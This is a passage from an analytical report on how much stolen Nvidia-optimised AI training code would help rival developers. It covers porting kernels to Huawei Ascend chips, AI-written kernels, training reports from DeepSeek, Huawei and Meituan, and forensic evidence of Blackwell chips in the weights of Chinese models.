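Tensor parallelism could not go beyond eight chips. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests. At six, its total output fell and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

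Both jobs eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, and matched or exceeded the reference figures from its original software. Yu concludes that the cost of such a move comes mainly from engineering effort rather than the price of the hardware. The Huawei team's much more positive account of porting may still hold for ordinary models, since Yu chose two unusually awkward ones.

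Yu did not time the same jobs on Nvidia chips, so the study doesn't show how much speed was lost, and it counts patches rather than weeks of work. It covers one machine and one version of a young plugin, and Yu expects later releases to fix several of the bugs. Training would be harder in some ways because it adds the backward pass and constant communication across far more chips, and a fault that makes a grading service restart once can halt a whole training cluster. Reports of full training runs on Ascend are better evidence of these difficulties.

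The worst bugs corrupted numbers silently. To find them, Yu recommends running the same input through a trusted version of the software and comparing the results layer by layer. For stolen CUDA code, the obvious trusted version is the original running on Nvidia chips. A thief would need only a few of those chips, and export controls designed to keep out large clusters would hardly stop the thief from renting them.

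The Ascend chip itself can reach high utilisation. In *SGEMM-cube*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2025) implemented on an Ascend 910A a method that other researchers developed on Nvidia's tensor cores. The method multiplies 32-bit matrices on 16-bit hardware by splitting each number in two. They explain that schedules tuned for Nvidia's memory system don't carry over well. On Ascend, software has to manage every transfer between memories. The chip also performs more arithmetic for each byte it can fetch than an A100 does, so a kernel has to reuse its data about 1.4 times as much to keep the chip busy.

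After redoing the schedule, the team reached 65.3 TFLOP/s, or 77% of the method's maximum on the Ascend chip. The earlier researchers had reached 51 TFLOP/s on an A100, which has a higher 16-bit peak. The comparison is imperfect because the two programs differ in other ways, but moving to Ascend evidently did not severely reduce the method's performance. However, the result covers only one kernel, which is well understood and used mainly in scientific computing.

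### Portable languages

Engineers have less to port if they write kernels in a language that compiles for several chips. In Triton and TileLang, a programmer describes operations on whole tiles, and the compiler maps them to threads and memory.

Meta tested 16 Triton kernels written for GPUs on MTIA, its own AI chip. The kernels ranged from simple rearrangements of data to versions of attention. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that 11 moved across directly and ran fast enough for their purpose. The engineers had to correct some GPU code that relied on behaviour Triton leaves undefined. The other five kernels needed rewriting. Some of the changes were minor, but others added optimisations specific to MTIA, such as explicit reuse of data.

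About two-thirds of the kernels were easy to move, but Meta had already built a Triton compiler for the chip and required only "good enough performance to unblock the use cases", which is well short of near-peak speed. The kernels most worth stealing are the complex ones, and the paper adds that the best optimisations for these can differ so much between chips that separate versions are justified.

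Portable code can be slower on Nvidia's chips too. FlashAttention-4 ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast in the forward pass as a Triton version on the same B200, a Blackwell chip, even though the Triton version used instructions specific to that chip. Stashuk and colleagues closed this gap with TLX, an extension of Triton that gives programmers closer control of the hardware. But a kernel that uses this control to fit Blackwell is tied to Blackwell again. Triton files in a stolen codebase are therefore weak evidence that the code will be easy to move to other chips.

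### Kernels written by AI

AI systems can now write kernels, which might make porting much cheaper. Ascend is a difficult test for them because little public code for it exists. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCANN*, built a system that writes kernels in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language. It works in a loop:

1. A DeepSeek-V4 model receives the formula and data sizes of an operation, along with selected notes on the hardware, and writes several candidate kernels.
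2. The system compiles each candidate, compares its output with PyTorch's, and times it on a real Ascend 910B.
3. If a candidate fails, the model gets the error message and the relevant notes and tries again.
4. The model varies the working candidates over five generations, and the system keeps the best.

The main results cover six operations. The paper combines compilation and correctness into one success rate, so it doesn't show how many kernels compiled but gave wrong answers.

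| Operation | Compiled and correct | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GELU (applied to each number separately) | 100% | 2.71× |
| LayerNorm (rescales a row of numbers) | 90% | 2.71× |
| RMSNorm (a simpler rescaling) | 100% | 1.41× |
| Softmax | 100% | 0.98× |
| Addition combined with RMSNorm | 56% | 1.10× |
| Addition of a vector to every row | 0% | – |

Without the notes, the model never produced a working LayerNorm kernel. Adding a description of how Ascend programs work raised the success rate to 40%, adding rules about the hardware raised it to 60%, and adding a worked example raised it to 80%. Breaking just one of the hardware rules, that every data transfer must be a multiple of 32 bytes, caused about 40% of the initial failures. Experts needed five to eight hours to write the notes for each new type of operation. The system recognises twelve types, so a full set would take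 60 to 96 hours, which is a small barrier.

The larger test, by Qiu and colleagues, is a benchmark of 54 operations, but the reported results cover mostly the 14 simplest, which treat each number more or less separately. The system produced working kernels for 12 of these with the full notes and for 8 without any. On about 40 of the others, it used up the budget for calls to the model. Attention failed in all eight configurations because the model could not divide the work into pieces that fitted the chip's 200 KB buffer, and it mismatched the two halves of the program.

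A kernel can run and still be slow. The first version of LayerNorm ran at 0.39 times the speed of the baseline, and one round of repair with advice on dividing up the data raised that to 2.68 times. These figures compare the kernels with existing software, which can be inefficient, and not with the chip's peak. The largest speedup in the paper, 6.65-fold for RMSNorm in a small language model, came from replacing a standard version that kept the relevant units busy only 14.2% of the time. Such steps took about 11% of the model's running time, so Qiu and colleagues estimate that the new kernels would shorten the total by 8–10%.

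Benchmarks on better-documented hardware give similar results. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 46.6% of the correct AI-written kernels were slower than PyTorch's ordinary mode, and the median kernel was almost exactly as fast. The same kernel's speed-up differed between machines by a median factor of 2.15, and by a factor of 21.4 in the worst case. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on Nvidia's L20. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) uses tasks from real changes to open-source AI frameworks and tests whether the whole model stays accurate and runs faster. It concludes that current models cannot yet write correct and efficient Triton kernels for such work.

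It is hard to compare chips from different makers fairly because each maker has its own kernel language. An earlier benchmark of Nvidia, Huawei and Google chips used a separate language for each, so differences in its results could come from the language as well as the chip. *KernelGenBench* (2026) uses Triton for the same 110 operations on six hardware platforms and compares correctness, speed and cost under one procedure. This isolates the effect of the hardware better, but it leaves out hand-tuned CUDA, which is the code a thief would most want to port.

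All these results will soon be out of date. Qiu and colleagues tested only DeepSeek models, and a stronger model might well succeed at attention on Ascend. It would be unwise to protect a codebase on the assumption that AI systems will stay bad at this.

### How long a thief would need

For single kernels, these experiments roughly indicate r, the share of the original gain that a port recovers. It ranges from nothing, as when a Hopper kernel fails to start on Blackwell, to nearly everything, as with the matrix multiplication on Ascend. The experiments provide much less evidence about D, the delay. FlashAttention-3, which Nvidia engineers co-wrote, appeared in July 2024, about two years after Nvidia published the H100's design. But that period covers both getting round to the work and inventing a new kernel, so copying a known design should be faster.

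A thief has several advantages over the people in these tests. Qiu and colleagues' system started from a formula, while a thief has a finished kernel that shows which tricks work, and perhaps the laboratory's own tests and porting tools. The thief also doesn't have to port everything. The Ascend plugin that Yu used already includes attention kernels, so a developer with a working Ascend system needs only the parts of the stolen code that are better than what it already has.

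On the other hand, tests of single kernels understate the work of porting a whole training system, because one slow part can slow down every training step. If attention took 20% of a step and ran five times slower after porting, the step would take 1.8 times as long even if everything else ran at its old speed. Yu's bugs mostly came from combinations of features that worked separately, which no test of one kernel would reveal. Numerical errors too small to fail a kernel test may also spoil a training run after days.

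A laboratory could measure r and D directly on a real codebase. It could give an outside team one of its older training codebases and a rented cluster of non-Nvidia chips, let the team use AI tools, and record the utilisation of a test run each week. The resulting curve would give both values. Without such a test, estimates of the delay are largely guesswork, and a laboratory deciding how well to guard its kernels should plan for a port that takes weeks as well as one that takes a year.

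## Developers' reports of training on Nvidia and on Huawei chips

Without such a test, the best evidence about whole training systems comes from developers' reports on their own runs. These reports are observational. Developers use the chips they can get, adapt their code and sometimes their models to those chips, and usually publish only if the results are good.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a Hopper chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek-AI (2024) reports in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the main training stage used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours.

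The H800 resembles the H100 but has slower NVLink, the connection between the eight chips in a server. NVLink runs at 400 GB/s on the H800 instead of 900, according to DeepSeek's later paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). To make up for this, DeepSeek gave each server eight fast InfiniBand cards for traffic to other servers.

V3 depends heavily on these links because DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back, which took about as long as the computation when nothing was done to reduce the delay. DeepSeek addressed this mainly with a schedule called DualPipe, which runs the forward pass of one batch alongside the backward pass of another, so that one batch computes while the other communicates. DualPipe feeds batches into the pipeline of layers from both ends.

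DualPipe also reduces the time that chips spend waiting for work. With P pipeline stages, the waiting time per chip is:

- (P − 1)(F + B) for an ordinary schedule
- (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) for ZB1P, an earlier published improvement
- (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) for DualPipe

Here F and B are the times for a forward and a backward chunk of work, W is the part of B spent on corrections to the weights, and F&B is the time for a forward and a backward chunk run together. With V3's 16 stages, and with F and W at 1 unit each, B at 2 and F&B at 3, the waiting times are 45, 15 and 14 units. On these idealised numbers DualPipe hardly improves on ZB1P, so its main benefit must be hiding the communication.

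To hide the communication, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors for moving data, which left 15% of the tensor cores idle. It wrote parts of the communication code in PTX, Nvidia's instruction language one level below CUDA, so that this traffic would not disturb the multiprocessors doing arithmetic. DeepSeek evidently saw this arrangement as a stopgap, since it asks chipmakers to build a separate unit for communication.

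The links even affected the model definition, which normally depends little on the chip. DeepSeek's working figures are 160 GB/s for NVLink and 50 GB/s for InfiniBand, a ratio of 3.2, so DeepSeek limited each token to at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once to reach each server, and NVLink is fast enough to pass it on to an average of 3.2 experts there without adding time. With four servers, each token could therefore use up to 13 experts in the same communication time, although V3 uses only eight. An H100's NVLink is 2.25 times as fast, which would raise the ratio to about 7 and probably change the best limit.

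V3's 8-bit arithmetic needed another workaround. In theory, 8-bit numbers double the speed of matrix multiplication, but Hopper's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding the products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. After every 128 terms, DeepSeek's code moves the partial sums to the chip's general arithmetic units, which add them in 32 bits. It also gives each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so that an extreme value reduces precision only within its block. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

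### What other developers could reuse

Another owner of H800s could reuse almost all of this code unchanged. An H100 owner could probably run it too, but some of its settings compensate for the H800's slower links, which the H100 doesn't have. A Blackwell owner would need to rewrite the 8-bit kernels, because they use WGMMA, a Hopper matrix instruction that Blackwell dropped. The new kernels could omit some of the code that works around Hopper's lack of hardware block scaling, which Blackwell supports. The PTX would not run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

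The methods are useful to any developer of a mixture-of-experts model, who can overlap communication with arithmetic or limit how many servers each token is sent to. V3's way of spreading work among the experts doesn't depend on the chip either. The code adds a small bias to each expert's score, then lowers the bias if the expert has too much work and raises it if the expert has too little.

DeepSeek described these methods in its V3 report and later published several of its kernels and communication libraries. One of them, DeepEP, was open source by May 2025, five months after the report. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey, says that DeepEP includes kernels that send tokens to their experts and collect the results, support for 8-bit numbers, and separate low-latency kernels for running a finished model.

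As with FlashAttention, when free code is this good, a thief gains only from whatever makes the private code better. Suppose a rival reaches 25% utilisation on its Hopper chips with ordinary public code, and stolen code would raise that to 38%, increasing the chips' output by 52%. If the rival can reach 35% with DeepSeek's free libraries, the same theft adds less than 9%. These percentages are made up, but any good public release reduces the gain from theft in this way. The free libraries would still raise the rival's output by 40%, and codebase security could not prevent that.

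Publication also lets other people improve the code. They have improved the DualPipe schedule, so a stolen copy of the original would now be worse than the public version. DualPipe needs two copies of the model's parameters because it feeds the pipeline from both ends. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that later work found this two-way feeding unnecessary and removed it.

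Some private code still has value despite DeepSeek's libraries, which suit Hopper clusters like DeepSeek's own. A laboratory that trains on tens of thousands of Blackwell chips has other problems to solve, and its solutions may be well ahead of anything public.

### Pangu Ultra MoE: a model chosen for the chip

Huawei has trained a model of similar size on its own chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active for each token, and reports 30.0% utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's own tests. For example, it scored 81.3% against 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64.3% against 65.9% on a coding benchmark.

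The team designed a new model for the Ascend 910B instead of porting an existing one. It wrote a simulator of the chip, compared about 10,000 possible model shapes in it, and picked one that was fast in both training and use. The simulator predicted the duration of a real training step to within about 10%.

The resulting Pangu model is much like V3. Both have 61 layers, 256 experts per layer plus a shared one, eight active experts per token, and DeepSeek's method of compressing the data that attention stores. The clearest difference is width, which is 7,680 in Pangu and 7,168 in V3. A model with V3's width, depth and number of experts was among the eight fastest candidates in the simulation, but the wider version was faster because wider layers make better use of Ascend's high ratio of arithmetic to data movement. So DeepSeek's architecture carried over to another maker's chip with a small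 adjustment, within five months of the V3 report.

The system code carried over much less well. Pangu's engineers rejected DualPipe because it keeps a second copy of the parameters, and wrote their own method for overlapping communication with arithmetic. They split individual matrices across eight chips, which DeepSeek had avoided, and divided the experts into 32 groups, half as many as in V3. They also moved tokens differently. Each chip first shares its tokens with its counterparts in other servers, and the chips within each server then distribute the tokens to the assigned experts.

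The team started at 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 chips. The table gives the cumulative improvement the team reports after each main change, and the extra gain from each.

| Change | Cumulative improvement | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing or offloading intermediate results to save memory | 15.8% | 16% |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 28.6% | 11% |
| Reducing delays in the processors that send work to the chips | 49.2% | 16% |
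| Merging operations into single kernels | 58.7% | 6% |

New kernels contributed the least, although each step's share of the gain depends on the order of the steps, and the team already had fast attention kernels from an earlier model. Most of the gain came from managing memory, communication and the host processors. A thief would have to steal the whole training system, not just a directory of kernels, to get this work, and it would still be written for different hardware from the thief's.

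### MindVL: the same training task on both platforms

In *MindVL* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues at Huawei write that engineers cannot directly deploy Nvidia's widely used training framework, Megatron-LM, on Ascend chips. Nor can they directly deploy FlashAttention or Nvidia's library for low-precision training. The paper adds that simple adaptation is costly and reduces performance. Huawei maintains a set of libraries called MindSpeed to fill the gap, and the core of MindSpeed is an adaptation of Megatron-LM. Someone who stole code that extends Megatron-LM would therefore find part of the porting already done.

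MindVL's developers trained two sizes of the model, which handles images and text, on Huawei's Ascend chips. They replaced the FlashAttention calls with Huawei's own attention kernel. They also replaced convolutions, an operation common in image processing, with equivalent matrix multiplications, because Huawei's software ran convolutions slowly.

To check that the new framework computed correctly, the team trained models on the same data with it and with tools from the Nvidia ecosystem. The loss curves were similar, and the finished models' scores differed by no more than 1.5 points. This is the closest any of these reports comes to a controlled comparison, but it covers accuracy and not speed.

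Huawei's engineers started the larger version of MindVL, with 671 billion parameters, from the finished weights of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it on another 106 billion tokens, only 0.7% of the number DeepSeek had used. This is good evidence that Ascend chips can continue training a very large model, but not that they could have trained it from scratch. It also shows that weights are far easier to move between chips than the code that produced them, since Huawei's engineers could build on DeepSeek's weights without needing the code DeepSeek had used to train them on H800s.

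### LongCat-2.0: a customer's claim

The Pangu and MindVL reports come from the company that designs the chips, whereas *LongCat-2.0* (2026) is a model page from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models. Meituan states that it trained the model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which are large groups of closely linked AI chips. The run covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days". Meituan reports no rollbacks to an earlier saved state.

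According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, the cluster has more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Meituan did not name their maker. The chips are probably Huawei's. A Chinese news report, *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), says the engineers handled faults in HCCL, Huawei's communication library. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) also lists Huawei's Atlas 950 superpods among its keywords.

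The engineering problems in 杨's account resemble those Yu had when moving two finished models to Ascend. Meituan's team wrote its own operators that give the same answer every time, and compared results bit by bit to catch silent errors. Automatic recovery and better handling of communication failures cut the daily fault rate by more than 70%. Utilisation also improved substantially, but 杨 gives the improvement only as a multiple, without a starting level.

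Meituan has since released the model's weights, so anyone can test how good the model is. The weights don't reveal which chips produced them.

### DeepSeek's reported failure on Ascend

In August 2025, however, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips and had failed to complete the run. If this is accurate, it is the most relevant case, because DeepSeek had what the claim assumes a thief would have, excellent code tuned to Hopper and a reason to use it on other chips. DeepSeek also had the help of the engineers who wrote the code, which a thief would lack.

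Huawei had published its Pangu results three months earlier, so its chips could evidently train a model of that size. One explanation for DeepSeek's difficulty is that Huawei chose its model to suit the chip and knew its own software well, while DeepSeek had developed its methods for Nvidia's hardware. Timing may also have mattered, since Huawei's software was improving quickly and Meituan succeeded almost a year later, possibly on newer machines. DeepSeek may also have been able to finish the run with a few more months of work, but judged that switching to Nvidia chips would be faster. In that case, a developer with no Nvidia chips might have persisted.

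Yu's tests showed that DeepSeek's later V4 runs on Ascend, but they involved no training. The next section examines traces of Blackwell in V4, which are evidence about which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

### Speed per chip

The utilisation figures in these reports are hard to compare because developers count differently. A fairer comparison uses the common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 TFLOP/s (10¹² operations per second) for each H800. The table applies the same rule to the other two large runs, using the Pangu Team's figure of 1.46 million tokens per second and 杨's figure of 1 trillion tokens per day for LongCat-2.0.

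| Model | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | TFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 1,543 | 343 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 243 | 57 |
| LongCat-2.0 | about 50,000, probably Ascend | 231 | 67 |

By this count, DeepSeek got about six times as much training out of each chip as Huawei did. Much of that difference comes from the hardware. Chen and colleagues list a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s for the H800 and 376 to 400 for two versions of the Ascend 910B, which makes the H800 about 2.5 times as fast. DeepSeek also did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the peak. Together these account for a factor of about five, leaving a factor of about 1.2 for code and everything else.

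That remainder is too uncertain to measure lock-in. The rule leaves out the work of computing the attention table, which grows with the length of the training texts, and Pangu's texts may have been longer than V3's. The rule also gives Pangu a utilisation of only about 15%, half of what Huawei reports, presumably because Huawei counts more operations or divides by a lower peak. V3's utilisation under the same rule is 35% of its 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. The Ascend code therefore looks better tuned than V3's if Huawei's 30% is compared with the 17%, but worse tuned if 15% is compared with 35%.

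The comparison is more informative about how many chips are needed. Meituan's cluster did about as much work as 10,000 H800s would have done at DeepSeek's rate. A developer that can buy 50,000 Ascend chips can therefore train large models without Nvidia, but it needs a much larger cluster and the electricity to run it. As in the earlier porting example, most of the value of stolen Hopper code to such a developer would come from porting it to Ascend.

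### What the reports leave out

None of these developers says how long a port took. Pangu came five months after the V3 report, so Huawei needed at most that long to adopt whatever was new in V3's architecture, but it had already trained models on Ascend. According to The Decoder, Meituan's team has existed only since 2023, so it took three years or less to learn to train at this scale on Chinese chips. It may also have gained some of its experience on Nvidia hardware, as the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes Meituan serving an earlier model on H800s.

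The reports also contain little information about failed attempts or the number of engineers. DeepSeek-AI puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. Developers tune their code in those trial runs, and a thief would benefit from all the omitted work, so the published cost of a run is a poor measure of what its code is worth.

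Technical reports seldom mention failures. The public knows of DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend only because people talked to a newspaper, and other developers may have abandoned similar attempts without anyone hearing of it. Public accounts therefore probably over-represent successes on Ascend. Huawei and Chinese developers also have reasons to publicize successes, since Huawei wants to sell chips and the Chinese government wants more companies to train on domestic hardware.

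Even complete and honest reports would not isolate the effect of the chip. The three large runs differ in the model, the data, the number format, the size of the cluster and the skill of the team, and each team adapted some of these to its hardware. To isolate the chip's effect, an experimenter would have to train one model on the same data on both kinds of chip, give two equally skilled teams the same number of weeks, and count operations the same way. That would be expensive, and a developer with enough chips of both kinds to do it would normally rather train two different models.

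## Forensic, court and trade evidence on which Nvidia chips Chinese developers use

Developers who get chips despite export controls rarely name them, so the evidence comes from criminal cases, trade figures, Nvidia's accounts and the model files the developers publish. The most detailed evidence is in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published on 12 November 2026. He found numerical patterns that match Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Nvidia needs a US licence to export those chips to China, and no one has reported one. If DePue is right, at least four Chinese developers have had access to the chips needed to run stolen Blackwell code.

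### How a chip leaves a pattern in the starting weights

Before training, software fills a model's weights with random numbers. PyTorch makes them with Philox, a generator whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. Engineers who reuse the same seed and settings get the same numbers, so they can repeat an experiment.

A chip fills billions of weights quickly by sharing the work among many threads, each with its own fixed sequence of numbers. Changing the number of threads changes where the numbers go. In DePue's simplified example, retold by Kasanmascheff in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, thread 1 fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 threads. With 40 threads, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. If there are T threads and all counting starts from zero, position p receives number ⌊p/T⌋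 from the sequence of thread p mod T.

T depends on how many processor cores (Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors) the chip has. According to Debian's copy of the PyTorch source file *rng_prims.py*, PyTorch groups threads into blocks of 256 and gives each core as many blocks as it can hold, which is eight if the core holds 2,048 threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) lists the totals.

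| Chips | Processor cores | Threads (T) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Small sets of weights can't be used to identify the chip, because the first 270,336 numbers are the same on all of these chips. In a table with rows of 7,168 numbers, the width of DeepSeek-V3, a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip would produce the same first 37 rows and part of the 38th, but all the numbers after that would differ.

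A PyTorch user had independently come across the effect and described it in a forum post, *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*. The user generated a million numbers from one seed on several Nvidia chips. An RTX 3090 and an A100 produced the same two numbers just before position 125,952 but different numbers at the next two positions. That position equals the 3090's thread count (82 cores with 1,536 threads each).

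### How the pattern survives training

Training changes most of a language model's weights, but some keep their starting values. The model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, including tokens that developers reserve and never use. Training may leave a row unchanged if its token never appears in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 still contains 57,344 of its original values, according to the Russian news report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). This number of values would fill exactly eight rows at V3's width.

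Other weights stay only weakly correlated with their starting values, but the correlation is detectable when there are enough of them. Among n unrelated pairs of numbers, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n, or 0.0001 for 100 million weights. A correlation of 0.01 would be 100 times as large, or 100 standard deviations (100 sigma) from zero.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses a different test to support the idea that starting values leave lasting traces. After training on about 10 billion tokens, each model could still be matched to its own starting point. Models with different seeds remained distinguishable even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. Those runs were far shorter than DeepSeek's, which covered trillions of tokens, so the surviving rows are the stronger evidence for the Chinese models.

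### How the search recovers the core count

DePue knew neither the seed nor the thread count, so he had to search for both:

1. He took a candidate seed and thread count and generated the starting values they would produce.
2. He compared these with the published weights and kept the combination that matched best.
3. He tested that combination, without adjusting it, on weights he had left out of the search.
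4. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, he also ran PyTorch on physical Blackwell chips and compared the output with the published weights.

The search covered roughly 6 trillion combinations, so some will match fairly well by chance. The best of N random matches tends to lie near √(2 ln N) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion. Unemployment Labs uses about 8. The strongest results for the six models range from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reached 20. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, though a high sigma can't rule out other hardware that produces the same layout.

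The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and V4-Flash comes close to a controlled experiment. DePue found the same seed in both models, so the seed can't explain the difference between their surviving values. A Hopper H100 reproduced all of V3's surviving values and none of V4-Flash's preserved rows. A Blackwell B300 did the opposite, reproducing 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows were closely correlated with its output, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. When DePue changed the seed by one, the matches disappeared. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 preserved rows he tested.

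The only alternative DePue has identified is AMD's MI300X. It normally has 304 active cores, but he confirmed on a real one that it produces the Blackwell layouts when only 148 or 152 are switched on. Nvidia and AMD chips give slightly different results in one calculation, which helps to tell them apart. Of the 377 surviving values in V4-Flash on which the two makers' chips differ, 363 match Nvidia and none match AMD.

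The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way. The setting of 152 is a little less odd than 148, since it is exactly half the chip, but few developers would idle half of every chip. Using either Nvidia's or AMD's chips would mean access to restricted hardware, since the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China. The difference matters for code theft because stolen Blackwell kernels would not run on AMD's chips.

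### Which developers match which generation

The table gives the six Blackwell matches and Unemployment Labs' estimates of how many chips each training run needed.

| Developer | Last earlier model listed as Hopper | Model matching Blackwell | Chips | Best estimate of number (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
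| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
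| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more training at the end, so the six models probably came from five large training runs. Six weeks before K3, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code, which it built on Hopper-era weights, but a small part of this model matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot therefore seems to have used two types of Blackwell system.

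The shift to Blackwell is recent and incomplete. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. On this evidence, stolen Hopper code would be more useful to these five developers than stolen Blackwell code. But a developer may have newer models that DePue couldn't read, or use different chips for other work.

DePue found no Nvidia pattern in the weights of Meituan's LongCat-2.0. This fits the company's account of training on other chips, but the absence of a pattern is weak evidence. He also found no such pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek used different hardware or different software, or that no starting values survived.

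The four companies that moved to Blackwell must also have replaced any Hopper kernels that depend on the matrix instruction Blackwell no longer supports. They therefore have engineers who can make Blackwell chips work well, or at least use public libraries that do, so stolen Blackwell code would help them only where it improves on what they already have.

### From starting weights to a training run

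The pattern identifies the chip that created the starting weights. A developer could create the weights on one machine and train on another, and a single server would be enough to leave the pattern. Some press accounts omit this distinction. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, writes that the models bear fingerprints "from training on Blackwell chips". DePue concludes only that the pattern supports, but does not prove, the inference that the models were trained on those chips.

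The best support comes from 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. DePue's reading matched the announcement every time, which suggests that developers normally create the starting weights on the kind of chip they train on. The true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence and assuming the cases are independent. The 24 models may also be unrepresentative, because a developer that wants to hide its chips could behave differently from one that announces them. One of the matches, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, is loose because its technical report names the GB200 for only one phase of training.

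Even if a model was trained entirely on Blackwell chips, no one can tell from its weights where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law.

DePue's chip counts depend on the same assumption. He estimates the total training compute using the usual six operations per active parameter per token, then divides it by what one chip can do at 35% utilisation in two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the ranges are wide, and the highest estimate for Kimi K3 is eight times the lowest. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers are not confident in the estimates.

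The best estimates for the five runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives a total of about 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* also gives a higher figure for Kimi K3, 4,500 chips instead of 2,000 to 3,000. The Vanguard reports that the study was revised on the day it was published, so these accounts may be based on an earlier version.

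If Moonshot used 2,500 chips for Kimi K3 at 35% utilisation, and stolen Blackwell code would have raised this to 45%, the same chips would have done the work of about 3,200. At the study's price of roughly $70,000 per chip, that would have saved Moonshot around $50 million in hardware. This is a lot of money for a file that a thief can copy, but modest compared with the cost of a frontier laboratory's research.

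### Checks by other people

Anyone can download the weights and repeat most of the analysis, so the study is easier to check than reports based on unnamed officials. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, reports DePue's statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results. The researchers did not give their names, and both companies compete with the developers in question.

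Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by the website New Runtime, which found data for only five sets of weights in the public code repository, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro missing. New Runtime also found no outside group that had repeated all the tests on physical chips. Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers his scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request. The Vanguard found no comment from the four Chinese companies in the coverage it reviewed.

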